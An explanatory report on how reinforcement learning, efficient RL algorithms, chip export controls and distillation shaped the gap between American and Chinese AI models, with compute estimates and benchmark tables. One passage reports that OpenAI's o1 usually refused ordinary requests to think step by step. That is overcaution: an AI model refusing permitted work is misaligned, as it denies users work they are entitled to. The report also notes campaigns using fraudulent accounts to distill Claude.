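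Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of RL, and capability scores combine it with the effects of everything else. A rough estimate of RL's contribution is the part of the capability gain that pretraining loss doesn't explain. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* takes a similar approach to 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It fits a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date. At a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, or 52% (95% range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured log-perplexity on web text instead of code, which answers one of Ord's objections for open models, though not for OpenAI's.

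So roughly half of recent progress in open models came from something other than better prediction of text. That half can't all be credited to RL compute, because it also includes better algorithms, better tasks, longer reasoning, and distillation from stronger models, which can improve a model with very little RL. Epoch AI has the same difficulty isolating the effect of RL compute in the earlier acceleration around the first reasoning models, because developers increased RL and inference compute within the same few months. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, and suggests that recent RL had not focused on tasks of that kind.

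Subtraction also works only if the two stages contribute separately. In the chess models, better pretraining raised the gain from each tenfold increase in RL, and Cursor's Qwen experiment suggests something similar. If the same is true of frontier models, the faster pretraining of 2026 would have increased the gain from the same amount of RL, and some of the improvement could not be credited to either stage alone.

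Developers also reached large-scale RL at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, observes that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. It suggests that Anthropic may have scaled up RL for reasoning later. In that case, some of the frontier's progress after Ord's forecast came from a second company passing through the phase he described, in which scaling up RL adds little to total compute. The speed of that progress would not be evidence that RL had come to need less compute beyond parity with pretraining.

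## Did chip controls cause the compute-saving algorithms?

Chip controls probably made Chinese developers care more about efficiency, but there is little evidence that they caused GRPO, DAPO, GSPO or CISPO. The algorithms came after the controls, and some Chinese researchers say that scarcity pushes them to economise. But the teams behind these algorithms gave technical reasons for their work, and developers with plenty of chips wanted similar savings. The algorithms also make up for only a small part of the gap in compute.

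### The claim and its critics

The claim is that Chinese labs found these methods because they were short of chips, and that without the controls they would have found them later or not at all. This depends on what the same researchers would have done with more chips, so it is not enough to show that a method saves compute or that its inventors had few chips.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* says, "Scarcity fosters innovation," and describes China's efficient training methods as a direct result of the American controls. The Diplomat (2025) suggests that without the controls, Chinese companies might just have copied American companies' huge capital spending.

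Some Chinese researchers partly agree. Lin Junyang, then technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that "when you're poor, things like algorithm-infrastructure co-optimization become necessary", and that rich developers have little incentive to do it (translation from ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). According to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), which Liang has not confirmed, he told investors that American labs don't develop the ability to cut costs because they don't have to.

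RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary first published in The Wire China, disputes the claim that chip controls caused the compute-saving algorithms. It argues that efficiency gains are a natural part of AI development everywhere, and gives OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as an example. It adds that a shortage of compute limits experiments, and so what researchers discover.

People debating the controls often treat three questions as one: whether the controls caused the compute-saving methods, whether the methods offset the controls, and whether the controls were worth imposing. The third question also depends on military risk, lost chip sales and many other factors that can't be judged from evidence about algorithms.

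### Dates and motives

All four algorithms came out after the American rules of October 2022 and October 2023.

| Algorithm | Published | Months after first rule | Months after second rule | Problem the developers reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | February 2024 | 16 | 4 | PPO's critic used too much memory and compute |
| DAPO | March 2025 | 29 | 17 | Other labs kept their RL recipes secret, and plain GRPO scored poorly |
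| CISPO | June 2025 | 32 | 20 | Clipping removed rare but useful words |
| GSPO | July 2025 | 33 | 21 | Long runs collapsed |

The claim predicts this order, but nearly all Chinese work on chatbots would fit it, since ChatGPT appeared almost two months after the first rule. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) indicates that DeepSeek began only in 2023, so it has no earlier record to compare. DAPO, CISPO and GSPO also came out within ten months of o1 and six months of R1, when RL for long reasoning had suddenly become important to every developer. This new interest in RL explains their timing at least as well as the chip rules do.

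Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) ran the closest statistical test in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints for terms linked to six kinds of efficiency, including compression and cheaper training. For each quarter, they subtracted the American count from the Chinese count and measured how the difference had changed since the third quarter of 2022. After the October 2022 rule, the Chinese count rose relative to the American count in several areas.

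This is consistent with a response to the controls, but it is weak evidence for one. Jin and colleagues used raw counts, not shares. If Chinese AI research doubles while the share concerning efficiency stays at 5%, the number of efficiency papers doubles with no shift in emphasis. Their data also start in 2022, so they cover only three quarters before the rule. The study also has no category for RL. The abstracts of *DeepSeekMath* and *DAPO* contain none of the listed search terms, so the study probably doesn't count either paper as efficiency research.

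The developers' stated motives differ. *DeepSeekMath* presents the critic as a technical burden that any developer would want to remove. The DAPO team says it wanted to reproduce results whose key details OpenAI and DeepSeek had withheld. These explanations don't rule out a chip shortage as a contributing cause, because developers have little reason to discuss their chip supply in a technical paper.

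Liang was more direct in a July 2024 interview, saying that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He also said that DeepSeek studied new model structures to get stronger models from limited resources. This is good evidence that scarcity influenced the company's priorities. But according to the same interview, one of DeepSeek's best-known savings, an attention design called MLA that cut memory use to 5–13% of the usual amount, began with a young researcher who had the idea after reviewing how attention methods had evolved. DeepSeek then assigned a team, which spent months making it work. Scarcity may better explain why the company backed the idea than how the researcher came up with it.

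### Savings at labs with plenty of chips

If developers with abundant compute found similar savings, scarcity was not necessary to produce them. This is hard to check because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish little about training. One clue is Liang's estimate, given in an interview, that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model structure and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data.

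Liang said this 21 months after the first chip rule and five months after DeepSeek published GRPO. If he was right, the labs with the most chips were still the most efficient, and they had kept many of their methods to themselves. But his estimate seems to be mainly about pretraining, so it isn't evidence that any of those labs had an equivalent of GRPO. Epoch AI was undecided about RL. Scarcity might have made DeepSeek more efficient than OpenAI, but OpenAI might have been ahead because it had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023.

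Some similar work is public. In 2023 American researchers published DPO, a form of preference tuning that needs no critic. DPO shows that researchers outside China also wanted to simplify PPO, although it isn't a substitute for GRPO because it normally uses answers collected before training instead of fresh rollouts. Meta also invested heavily in more efficient RL through its ScaleRL study. Lin's view that rich developers have little incentive to economise is therefore too strong.

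The savings also don't closely match the shortages. Lin said that serving customers already took up the vast majority of his team's compute. A shortage of compute for serving should encourage more efficient inference, and MLA and DeepSeek's later attention designs fit that well. The RL algorithms fit less well. GRPO mainly saves memory, but the H800 chip that Nvidia made for China had as much memory as the H100. DAPO generates extra rollouts, and its team reported savings in updates, which would be an odd measure to choose if the main aim was to save GPU-hours. GSPO and CISPO mainly fixed training problems, although MiniMax also advertised its low rental bill.

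### What economists have found

Economists have better evidence on earlier export controls, because they can compare affected companies with similar unaffected ones. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 US rule on products with both civilian and military uses. The US government planned to restrict 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. The study compares Chinese firms that had imported restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones, before and after 2007.

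The affected firms' imports of restricted products from the United States fell by 89.5%, and purchases from other countries did not make up the loss. Their spending on research and development rose by 49.1% relative to the comparison group, and their patent applications rose by 41.3%. Patents related to the restricted technologies rose by 65.1%, but patents on other subjects also rose, by 41.6%, so the firms did more than replace what they had lost. Chinese suppliers of the restricted products more than quadrupled their related patent applications.

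Liu and colleagues tested whether copying could explain the result by counting only patents that China later granted, since Chinese law doesn't allow patents on technology already known abroad, and found that these rose too. The patent results also held when they matched firms on size, growth and past research, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. Another method, which needed a smaller sample, gave similar estimates, though several were statistically uncertain.

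*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank study, found the opposite effect for a different kind of restriction. It covered 182 Chinese firms linked to the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. After the listings, these firms produced fewer and weaker patents than similar firms did. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, and it was smaller for firms that started with more patents.

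Both results can be right, because losing a product gives a firm a reason to develop a replacement, while losing research partners takes away some of its ability to do so. Liang said that everyone on the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model was local, so DeepSeek is closer to the first case. But AI chips are also the equipment on which researchers test new algorithms, which was probably not true of most products in the 2007 rule. Neither study covers the 2022 controls, and patents are a poor measure of methods that developers give away in papers. The studies make induced innovation plausible for Chinese AI, but they don't show that it produced any of the four algorithms.

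### Scarcity as incentive and obstacle

RAND's point that every developer gains from efficiency weakens the case that chip controls caused these algorithms, but a shortage could still strengthen the incentive to develop them. At $2 per GPU-hour, a method that halves the compute needed for a run of 500,000 GPU-hours saves $500,000. For a developer that can't get more chips, it also frees GPU time for work that would otherwise not happen, which may be worth much more than the rental price. But the same method saves $10 million on a run of 10 million GPU-hours, so the developers with the most compute may have the most to gain.

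The objection that discovery requires experiments is harder to answer. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, collected 36 pretraining techniques used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute went into the papers that introduced them. About half could have been developed on hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. A quarter needed a negligible number of operations because they rearranged a calculation without changing its result. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

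GRPO's first experiment seems to have needed similarly little compute. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions, with 64 rollouts per question, each at most 1,024 tokens long. One pass through the questions would take at most about 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, including the models that supplied rewards and reference probabilities. Eight H100s could do that in roughly three weeks at 5% utilization. Liang reportedly told investors that exploratory research needs ideas more than chips.

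These figures support the view that a lab with few chips can invent useful methods. They also weaken the case that the controls caused the algorithms, since a shortage would hardly have affected an experiment this small. But Barnett counts only the experiments in successful papers, leaving out failed attempts, later tests on large models, and all RL. The compute used to develop new pretraining techniques was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. RL research can also take far more compute than GRPO's first experiment did. Meta's study would have occupied 512 chips for more than a month.

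Scarcity may also affect which ideas researchers try. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, said at the Beijing conference that Chinese teams can improve on an established approach with very few chips, but that too few people take risks on new approaches. He blamed business conditions and culture more than chips. All four algorithms are improvements of the kind he described, since each modifies PPO or a method derived from it. Nobody can count the ideas that Chinese labs missed for lack of compute, so the net effect of scarcity on discovery is unknown.

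### Do the methods offset the controls?

*Whack-a-Chip* (2024) argues that better software can overcome limits on hardware, using models from the Chinese company Tencent as its main example. But it also reports that major Chinese firms were still getting restricted chips, so a strong Chinese model doesn't prove that software made up for missing hardware.

The savings from RL algorithms are small next to the gap in compute. DAPO and CISPO each roughly halved the number of updates. If either also halved the GPU-hours for RL, a developer whose RL takes 10% as much compute as pretraining would cut its total training compute by only about 5%. If RL takes as much compute as pretraining, the cut would be a quarter. Lin put the American advantage in compute at 10 to 100 times. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that strict enforcement of the controls would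 raise the gap between American and Chinese compute in 2027 from 6 times to 12.

According to minutes of an investor meeting, DeepSeek estimates that it gets results comparable to those of leading American companies with about a twentieth of the compute, but 12 to 18 months later. Zhang (2026), in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reports these figures and notes that DeepSeek had not confirmed the minutes. Much of the twentyfold saving may come from the delay. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. Over 12 to 18 months, that is a factor of 3 to 5, leaving 4 to 7 for everything else DeepSeek did differently. The calculation is rough because the threefold rate comes from pretraining. In the same minutes, Liang attributes all of DeepSeek's disadvantages in talent, models and applications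 to its lack of compute, which suggests that efficiency had not offset the controls.

Published methods also reach developers with more chips. Meta, for example, built ScaleRL around MiniMax's CISPO. Earlier, Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, applied the training setup from DeepSeek's V2 paper to his own models, according to ChinaTalk. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies often mention Chinese open models in their papers, though American patents almost never do. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they use any of the four algorithms. Either way, they can read DeepSeek's papers while keeping their own methods secret.

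If both sides adopt a method that halves the compute needed, a leader with ten times more compute still has ten times more. Where each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, the follower trails by as many points as before. Near a ceiling, the follower catches up somewhat, because the leader has little left to gain. On the earlier example curve, which has a ceiling of 61%, a follower with 2,500 GPU-hours trails a leader with 25,000 by about 18 points. After both adopt the method, the follower trails by 7. The leader can respond by moving to harder tasks or a better base model, where the ceiling is higher.

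Algorithms are only one possible reason Chinese models have stayed close to American ones. In November 2026 an American official told Reuters that the US government considered large-scale distillation of American models the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

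## Distilled models: learning reasoning from another model's answers

A developer that can learn from a stronger model needs much less RL compute of its own. In Alibaba's tests, an 8-billion-parameter model improved more through distillation than through RL, using a tenth of the GPU-hours. But somebody has to train the teacher first, and in the clearest case of a student surpassing its teacher, the student received about as much RL as the teacher had. The most efficient form of distillation also requires the teacher's token probabilities, which a developer has for its own models and for open ones, but rarely for a rival's closed models.

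### Three ways to learn from a teacher

In the simplest method, the teacher solves many problems, writing out its reasoning, and the student learns to predict that text token by token, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek made its small R1 models this way, using about 800,000 examples from R1's third training stage. According to the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company kept only correct responses to the reasoning problems and removed reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. Each student went through the examples two or three times.

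Written text shows the student only one token at each position, although the teacher assigned probabilities to many. A second method therefore trains the student on those probabilities. Suppose the teacher, partway through a problem, gives 60% to "so", 30% to "therefore" and 10% to "wait", and then writes "so". A student trained on the probabilities also learns from the 10% on "wait" that this is a reasonable place to stop and check. The French developer Mistral used this method after ordinary fine-tuning made its 3-billion-parameter model brittle and prone to endless repetition. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that learning from the probabilities of another Mistral model, Magistral Small 1.2, made the small model less verbose and its later RL more stable.

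In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher grades every token. *Muted Distillation* (2026) gives the usual formula:

grade = ln(teacher's probability for the token) − ln(student's probability for it)

If the student gave a token a 50% probability and the teacher would have given it 5%, the grade is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave it 60% and the teacher 90%, the grade is +0.4. In GRPO, every token in a rollout gets the same credit, but here a bad step can get a low grade in an otherwise good rollout. The student also gets feedback on its own mistakes, which the teacher's text might never contain.

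The teacher can grade the student's answer in more or less detail. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) explains that comparing the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position takes a lot of compute, so most developers compare them only for the token the student wrote. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses a compromise, comparing probabilities for the 16 tokens the student rates most likely.

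Grading takes little time because the teacher processes a finished rollout all at once. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), each training step took 868 seconds with one model grading and only 20% longer with three, because generating the student's rollouts took up most of the step. Generation is therefore as slow in on-policy distillation as in RL, and distillation saves compute mainly by needing fewer rollouts.

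### Which methods work without the teacher's internals

| Method | Who writes the text | What the developer needs from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Teacher | Its reasoning and answers |
| Token probabilities | Usually the teacher | Probabilities at every position |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Probabilities for text the student wrote |

Only the first method works with text alone. The other two need the teacher's parameters or a service that returns probabilities, and they are easiest when both models divide text into the same tokens.

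Even the first method is harder if the teacher's owner hides the reasoning or shows only a summary, as OpenAI does. In one of DeepSeek's published training examples, the model gets halfway through a maths problem, writes, "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps", and goes back over its work. The solution that follows leaves out the check, so a student that saw only the solution would learn the finished argument but not the habit of checking it. Asking for the reasoning may not help either. When Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 for *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), they left out the instruction to think step by step because such requests usually triggered refusals.

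If a teacher model's reasoning is hidden, its final answers can still be used to check a student's own attempts. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) explains that, for maths problems with no known answer, Nvidia treated the most common answer among the generated solutions as correct. But a developer with only the answers has to generate the reasoning itself. If its model gets a problem right in 5% of attempts, it needs about 20 rollouts to get one correct example. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes the developer use much of the compute that distillation would have saved. The exact amount is hard to estimate because few public experiments seem to compare full, summarised and hidden reasoning from the same teacher.

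### RL and distillation on the same model

DeepSeek and Alibaba have each compared RL with distillation by applying both to the same starting model. DeepSeek used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model, and Alibaba used an 8B model that had already learned from its teachers' written reasoning. The two developers used different versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, so those scores can be compared only within each developer's pair of results.

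| Student and training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, RL alone | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B, R1's written reasoning | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% | – |
| Qwen3-8B, before the test | 55.0% | 55.6% | 42.0% | – |
| Qwen3-8B, RL added | 67.6% | 61.3% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| Qwen3-8B, on-policy distillation added | 74.4% | 63.3% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

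In DeepSeek's test, the distilled model scored almost 26 points higher on AIME than the RL model, although the RL run lasted more than 10,000 updates. Part of this gap came from DeepSeek's RL recipe, since DAPO later reached 50% from the same base. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a model of the same size trained with large-scale RL, scored 79.5%. So RL can beat this kind of distillation at 32 billion parameters, but it needs a better recipe than DeepSeek's and probably more compute.

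RL alone works less well on smaller models. DeepSeek's early experiments with a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model produced no meaningful gains on AIME, because the models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. In a later experiment, RL raised a 7B maths model to only 22.3%, while a distilled model of the same size, with a newer base, scored 55.5%. Distillation can give a small model solutions that it would almost never find on its own.

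The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) offers a cleaner test of compute. Alibaba trained two versions of a model from the same checkpoint, one with RL and one with on-policy distillation, both only on maths and programming. RL added 12.6 points on AIME 2024, while on-policy distillation added 19.4 with a tenth of the GPU-hours. These figures exclude the compute used for the teachers, which were Alibaba's own 32B and 235B models. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba later trained its small vision models in the same sequence, first on written answers and then with on-policy distillation.

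Alibaba also argues that distillation expanded what the model could solve, because pass@64 rose on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME after distillation but not after RL. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation, but it is weak evidence. Each test has 30 questions, and both scores rose by only one question, which on the 2024 test was a rise from 90.0% to 93.3%.

### The compute saved, with the teacher included

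DeepSeek published enough detail about its 32B test for a rough estimate of the saving. Each update in the RL run used 512 rollouts, so 10,000 updates used 5.12 million. If they averaged 4,000 tokens, the figure Epoch AI assumed for R1-Zero, and each token took 8 FLOP per parameter for generation and training, then

RL: 5.12 million × 4,000 × 32 billion × 8 ≈ 5.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP

The distilled model learned from 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. With two and a half passes over them,

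distillation: 4.3 billion × 2.5 × 32 billion × 6 ≈ 2.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP

That saves only about 60% of the FLOP. The saving in GPU-hours is much larger because distillation, like pretraining, uses more of the chips' capacity than RL does. In the table, the assumed utilization is 30% for distillation and 2–5% for RL. The later rows add the teacher's compute one component at a time.

| What the total includes | GPU-hours |
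|---|---|
| RL alone on the 32B model | 29,000–73,000 |
| Training the student on the examples | about 2,000 |
| Also creating the examples | about 7,000 |
| Also the rest of the RL for R1-Zero and R1 | about 149,000 |
| Also training R1's base model, V3 | about 2.9 million |

Distilling a 32B student takes between a tenth and a quarter of the GPU-hours of RL alone if the developer already has the teacher, but at least twice as many if it has to train R1 first. DeepSeek would need to distill three to six students of this size to save the 147,000 GPU-hours it reported for R1. It released six distilled models, four of them smaller than 32B. This comparison slightly understates the value of distillation, because the distilled model was also much better than the one trained with RL alone, and R1 was itself a valuable product.

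A developer that collects the examples from someone else's model avoids nearly all of the teacher's cost. At $10 per million tokens, the 4.3 billion tokens would cost $43,000, plus the cost of any answers the developer discarded. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to Chinese developers short of compute because they can reuse the result of one expensive query, according to AsiaOne.

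### Can a student pass its teacher?

On-policy distillation by itself only pulls the student towards the teacher. Once both models give a token the same probability, that token's grade is zero and the student learns nothing more from it. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) describes a method intended to train the student past this point. One version also needs a copy of the teacher from before its RL training, which a rival is unlikely to provide.

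A student trained on its teacher's written reasoning can slightly outperform the teacher, because the developer keeps only the correct answers. DeepSeek saw this when it retrained its V3 base model on the output of an earlier R1 stage. Smaller students usually score below their teachers. A 32B student trained on R1's answers scored 7 points below R1 on the 2024 AIME. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, a 14B model trained on 1.4 million answers from OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 63.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 82.5% for o3-mini at high effort.

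Microsoft then ran RL for only 90 updates, using about 46,000 rollouts, less than a hundredth of R1-Zero's total. Epoch AI estimates that this took under 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, less than 0.01% of pretraining compute. By the usual rule, training on o3-mini's answers took about 1.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, so RL added only a few percent to that. RL raised the model's score on the 2025 AIME to 78.0%, close to o3-mini's. On OmniMath, a larger set of olympiad problems, the final model scored 81.9%, compared with 74.6% for o3-mini.

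A little RL after distillation can therefore produce large gains, at least in mathematics. But the new model also wrote about 1.5 times as many tokens, so some of the gain came from more inference compute. Its score on LiveCodeBench fell from 53.8% to 53.1%, which is unsurprising because the RL used only maths problems. Training beyond 90 updates brought no further gains. Abdin and colleagues suggest that the model may have been near the limit of its abilities, though they cut off rollouts at 31,000 tokens, which limited what RL could add.

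Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra is the clearest case of a student outperforming its teacher, and it needed much more RL. After training on R1's reasoning, it scored 66.4% on GPQA Diamond. RL raised this to 76.0%, above R1's 71.5%. *Llama-Nemotron* describes RL as crucial for surpassing the teacher. Epoch AI puts the RL at 140,000 H100 GPU-hours, or about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. That is nearly as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero and R1 together, on chips of similar speed. The FLOP figure assumes 30% utilization, which is high for RL. At 5%, it would be about 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup>.

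Nvidia's student also started from a stronger model than most followers could provide. It was derived from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose pretraining used roughly 12 times as much compute as V3's. The result shows that a student can surpass its teacher, but it does little to show that a developer short of compute could produce such a student.

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* trains an 8B student using two 4B models, one from before RL and one from after, so that the student can learn from the change RL made. If this works at larger sizes, a developer could run RL on a small model and transfer the improvement to a large one, which may take less compute than running RL on the large model directly.

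### Performance outside the main benchmarks

Distilled models often do worse on tests that their developers didn't focus on. Alibaba ran the 32B model distilled from R1 on a wide set of tests, alongside QwQ-32B and its own Qwen3-14B, which is also distilled. The tests included LiveBench, which covers many subjects; BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software tools correctly; and Multi-IF, which tests whether it follows instructions over several turns in several languages.

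| Test | R1's 32B student | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 49.6% | 69.5% | 70.4% |
| LiveBench | 45.6% | 72.0% | 71.3% |
| BFCL | 53.5% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Multi-IF | 31.3% | 68.3% | 74.8% |

R1's student scored 7 points below QwQ-32B on the 2024 AIME and 20 points below it on the 2025 test, which came out after DeepSeek had released the student. The student's score fell by 23 points between the two years, while R1's fell by only 10 in Alibaba's tests, so the 2025 test being harder doesn't fully explain the student's drop. Alibaba was testing a competitor's model, but Microsoft found a similar fall in R1's 70B student, from 69.3% to 51.5%.

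Qwen3-14B was also distilled but did not have this weakness, so distillation itself is probably not the cause. Alibaba used teacher models that covered a broader range of tasks, and also trained Qwen3-14B with on-policy distillation. DeepSeek trained its student models only on written examples, over three-quarters of them maths or programming, and did not use RL on them.

Phi-4-reasoning is also evidence against a general weakness in distilled models. Microsoft trained it on answers about maths, science, programming and safety, yet it and its RL version gained 30 to 60 points on planning and logic problems that the training had not targeted. However, Phi-4-reasoning recalled fewer facts on a test that asks for lists of books without giving the model any documents. It listed 4.9% of the correct titles, down from 8.2% before the training.

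In February 2026, Epoch AI still thought that heavily distilled models seemed more brittle overall. It also thought that a strong general agent probably has a minimum size, however the model is distilled. It didn't support either judgement with a controlled test, but both are consistent with how the small models distilled from R1 have performed.

### Copying long agent tasks

Final answers teach a student model little about how to do long agent tasks. Suppose an agent repairs a program over 100 steps by searching files, running tests and abandoning two wrong ideas. The final answer is a changed file of perhaps ten lines. Training on that file gives the student an example of a repair but doesn't show how the agent found the fault. DeepSeek's training examples also contained little of this process. Most were a single question and answer, which the company warns may limit performance in conversations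 over several turns.

Records of the whole task are better, and they are harder for a teacher's owner to hide. A user who runs the agent on their own computer can see every command and its result, even if the reasoning between them is hidden. But even a low error rate adds up over a long task. A student that makes an unrecoverable mistake in 1% of steps finishes a 20-step task 82% of the time and a 100-step task only 37% of the time. A mistake can also put the student in a situation that the teacher's records don't cover.

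On-policy distillation deals with this directly because, according to *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student determines where the teacher's supervision applies. *Muted Distillation* adapts the method to agents. It splits each of the student's turns into private thought and visible text, which includes the command, and withholds the thoughts from the teacher. The teacher still has to supply token probabilities, so the method doesn't help a developer that can only buy answers.

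Short tool use seems to transfer when the developer has those probabilities. Qwen3-14B scored 70.4% on BFCL and the larger Qwen3-32B scored 70.3%, although only the larger model had gone through the full RL stages. But BFCL tasks are much shorter than a day's software work. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan, who had less access, used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of programming agents, then trained a smaller model to organise such work, according to AsiaOne. This method copies visible plans, which is much easier than copying the skill to carry them out. For long tasks, a follower limited to a rival's answers probably still needs its own practice environments and RL.

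### One's own model or a rival's

A developer distilling its own large model has access to the model's full reasoning, output probabilities and every earlier checkpoint, and it can use several teachers at once. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version that sends each question to a specialist teacher for its subject, much as DeepSeek did with V4. But the developer has already spent compute on the teachers' RL. Distillation lets it make further models with less compute or combine several specialists, but does little to reduce the compute it needs for a new best model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek similarly calls distillation economical and effective but expects further advances to need stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

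When a follower distills a closed rival's model, the rival pays to train the teacher. The follower usually gets only text, possibly without the reasoning, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to train competitors. American officials accuse Chinese companies of this kind of distillation on an industrial scale. Distillation works better with more examples. When Nvidia increased its set of programming examples from 25,000 to 736,000, scores kept rising with no sign of levelling off. A better teacher also helps. Microsoft found that training on answers from o3-mini at high effort worked better than training on its answers at medium effort, which were about as useful as R1's. A follower that loses access to the best models can still learn from weaker ones, but the models it trains will probably be weaker as well.

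Open models fall between these cases. R1's parameters and reasoning are public, so Nvidia could use R1 as a teacher without DeepSeek's help, and any developer with enough chips to run it can use all three methods. Restrictions on a closed model's answers don't affect distillation from an open model, which is limited mainly by the quality of the best open model.

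## The 2026 limits on distillation and overseas computing

In 2026, a Chinese developer that couldn't import enough American chips could partly make up for them by training on the answers of American models (distillation) or by renting American chips in data centres outside China. Both became harder by the end of the year. OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their safeguards against distillation, and since 19 November a US rule has required licences for much of the rented computing. Z.ai's next large model is late. People familiar with Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, say the time between its major releases could double if it lost all its overseas computing. These reports suggest that restricting both substitutes can delay a follower by months. But they come from a few anonymous people, and the rule has had almost no time to affect anyone's training.

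### What American companies and officials allege

The largest published figures come from Anthropic, which attributed over 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day and, Anthropic said, came from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic also tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. OpenAI said users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning, which would teach a student model more than the answers alone.

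These numbers are far larger than the datasets in known distillation projects. DeepSeek trained its small R1 models on about 800,000 examples, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on 1.4 million answers. But a single training example can take many exchanges. If an agent sends the model 100 requests in the course of one task, 151 million exchanges would amount to only 1.5 million tasks. Developers also discard wrong and repetitive answers, and some of the traffic may have been ordinary use of Claude. Anthropic can't see how the answers were used.

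Outsiders can't check how Anthropic linked the accounts to particular companies. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with those companies and argues for tighter chip controls. These are reasons to treat the figures with some caution but not to dismiss them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case, an instance of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos, the strongest classes of Claude. The others involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. A student model usually learns more from a better teacher, so keeping distillers away from the strongest models may preserve part of the leader's advantage even if some copying continues.

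Anthropic says it uses what it learns from each operation to strengthen its safeguards, and that it shares information with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can prevent all distillation without refusing ordinary customers, because a question that produces useful training data can look like any other.

In September the US government also publicly accused Chinese companies of aggressive, targeted distillation on an industrial scale. Commerce Department officials had already raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, warning that some of this activity could amount to theft of intellectual property, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne. The Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against any that did amount to theft, but made no concrete commitments.

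The Chinese reply is correct about distillation, which is legal and common in other countries too. The disagreement is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

### Did distillation narrow the gap?

For the same investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These sources show that distillation has spread from university experiments to ordinary industrial use. Chinese companies have written software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare the training material for smaller models.

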